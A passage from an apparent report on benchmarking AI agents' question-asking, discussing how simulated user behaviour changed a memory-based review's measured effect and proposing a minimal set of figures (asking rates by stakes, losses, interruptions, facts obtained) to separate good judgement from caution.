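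The choice of user changed the measured effect of the memory-based review that Zhang and colleagues tested. With the review, GPT-6 Astra gained 11.7 points with the less forthcoming user but lost 2.5 under the original instructions. An evaluator who tested with only one of these users would have concluded either that the method helps or that it hurts, depending on the user.

The test was small, so the size of the swing is uncertain. Both sets of instructions told the user to release details gradually, and a user who explained everything at the start might change the results even more. Evaluators should therefore include at least one user who answers only what the agent asks and one who volunteers more, and report the results separately.

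### The smallest useful report

A benchmark could distinguish good judgement from caution with four sets of figures:

- how often the agent asked in tasks that needed a question and in tasks that didn't, at low and at high stakes;
- the average loss from its mistakes at each level, using stakes that the designers set before running any agents;
- the number of interruptions per task and the user-attention cost;
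- the share of needed facts it obtained.

Evaluators should report these figures for each simulated user, along with the number of tasks used to calculate each rate. Readers can then calculate sensitivity and bias from the asking rates and check whether the bias changes with the stakes. They can also choose their own weight for the interruptions and add the weighted total to the losses.

Actions that require the user's permission should be counted separately. An agent should always ask before taking them, however much the interruption burdens the user, so including these requests with ordinary questions would make an agent that follows the rules look biased towards asking.
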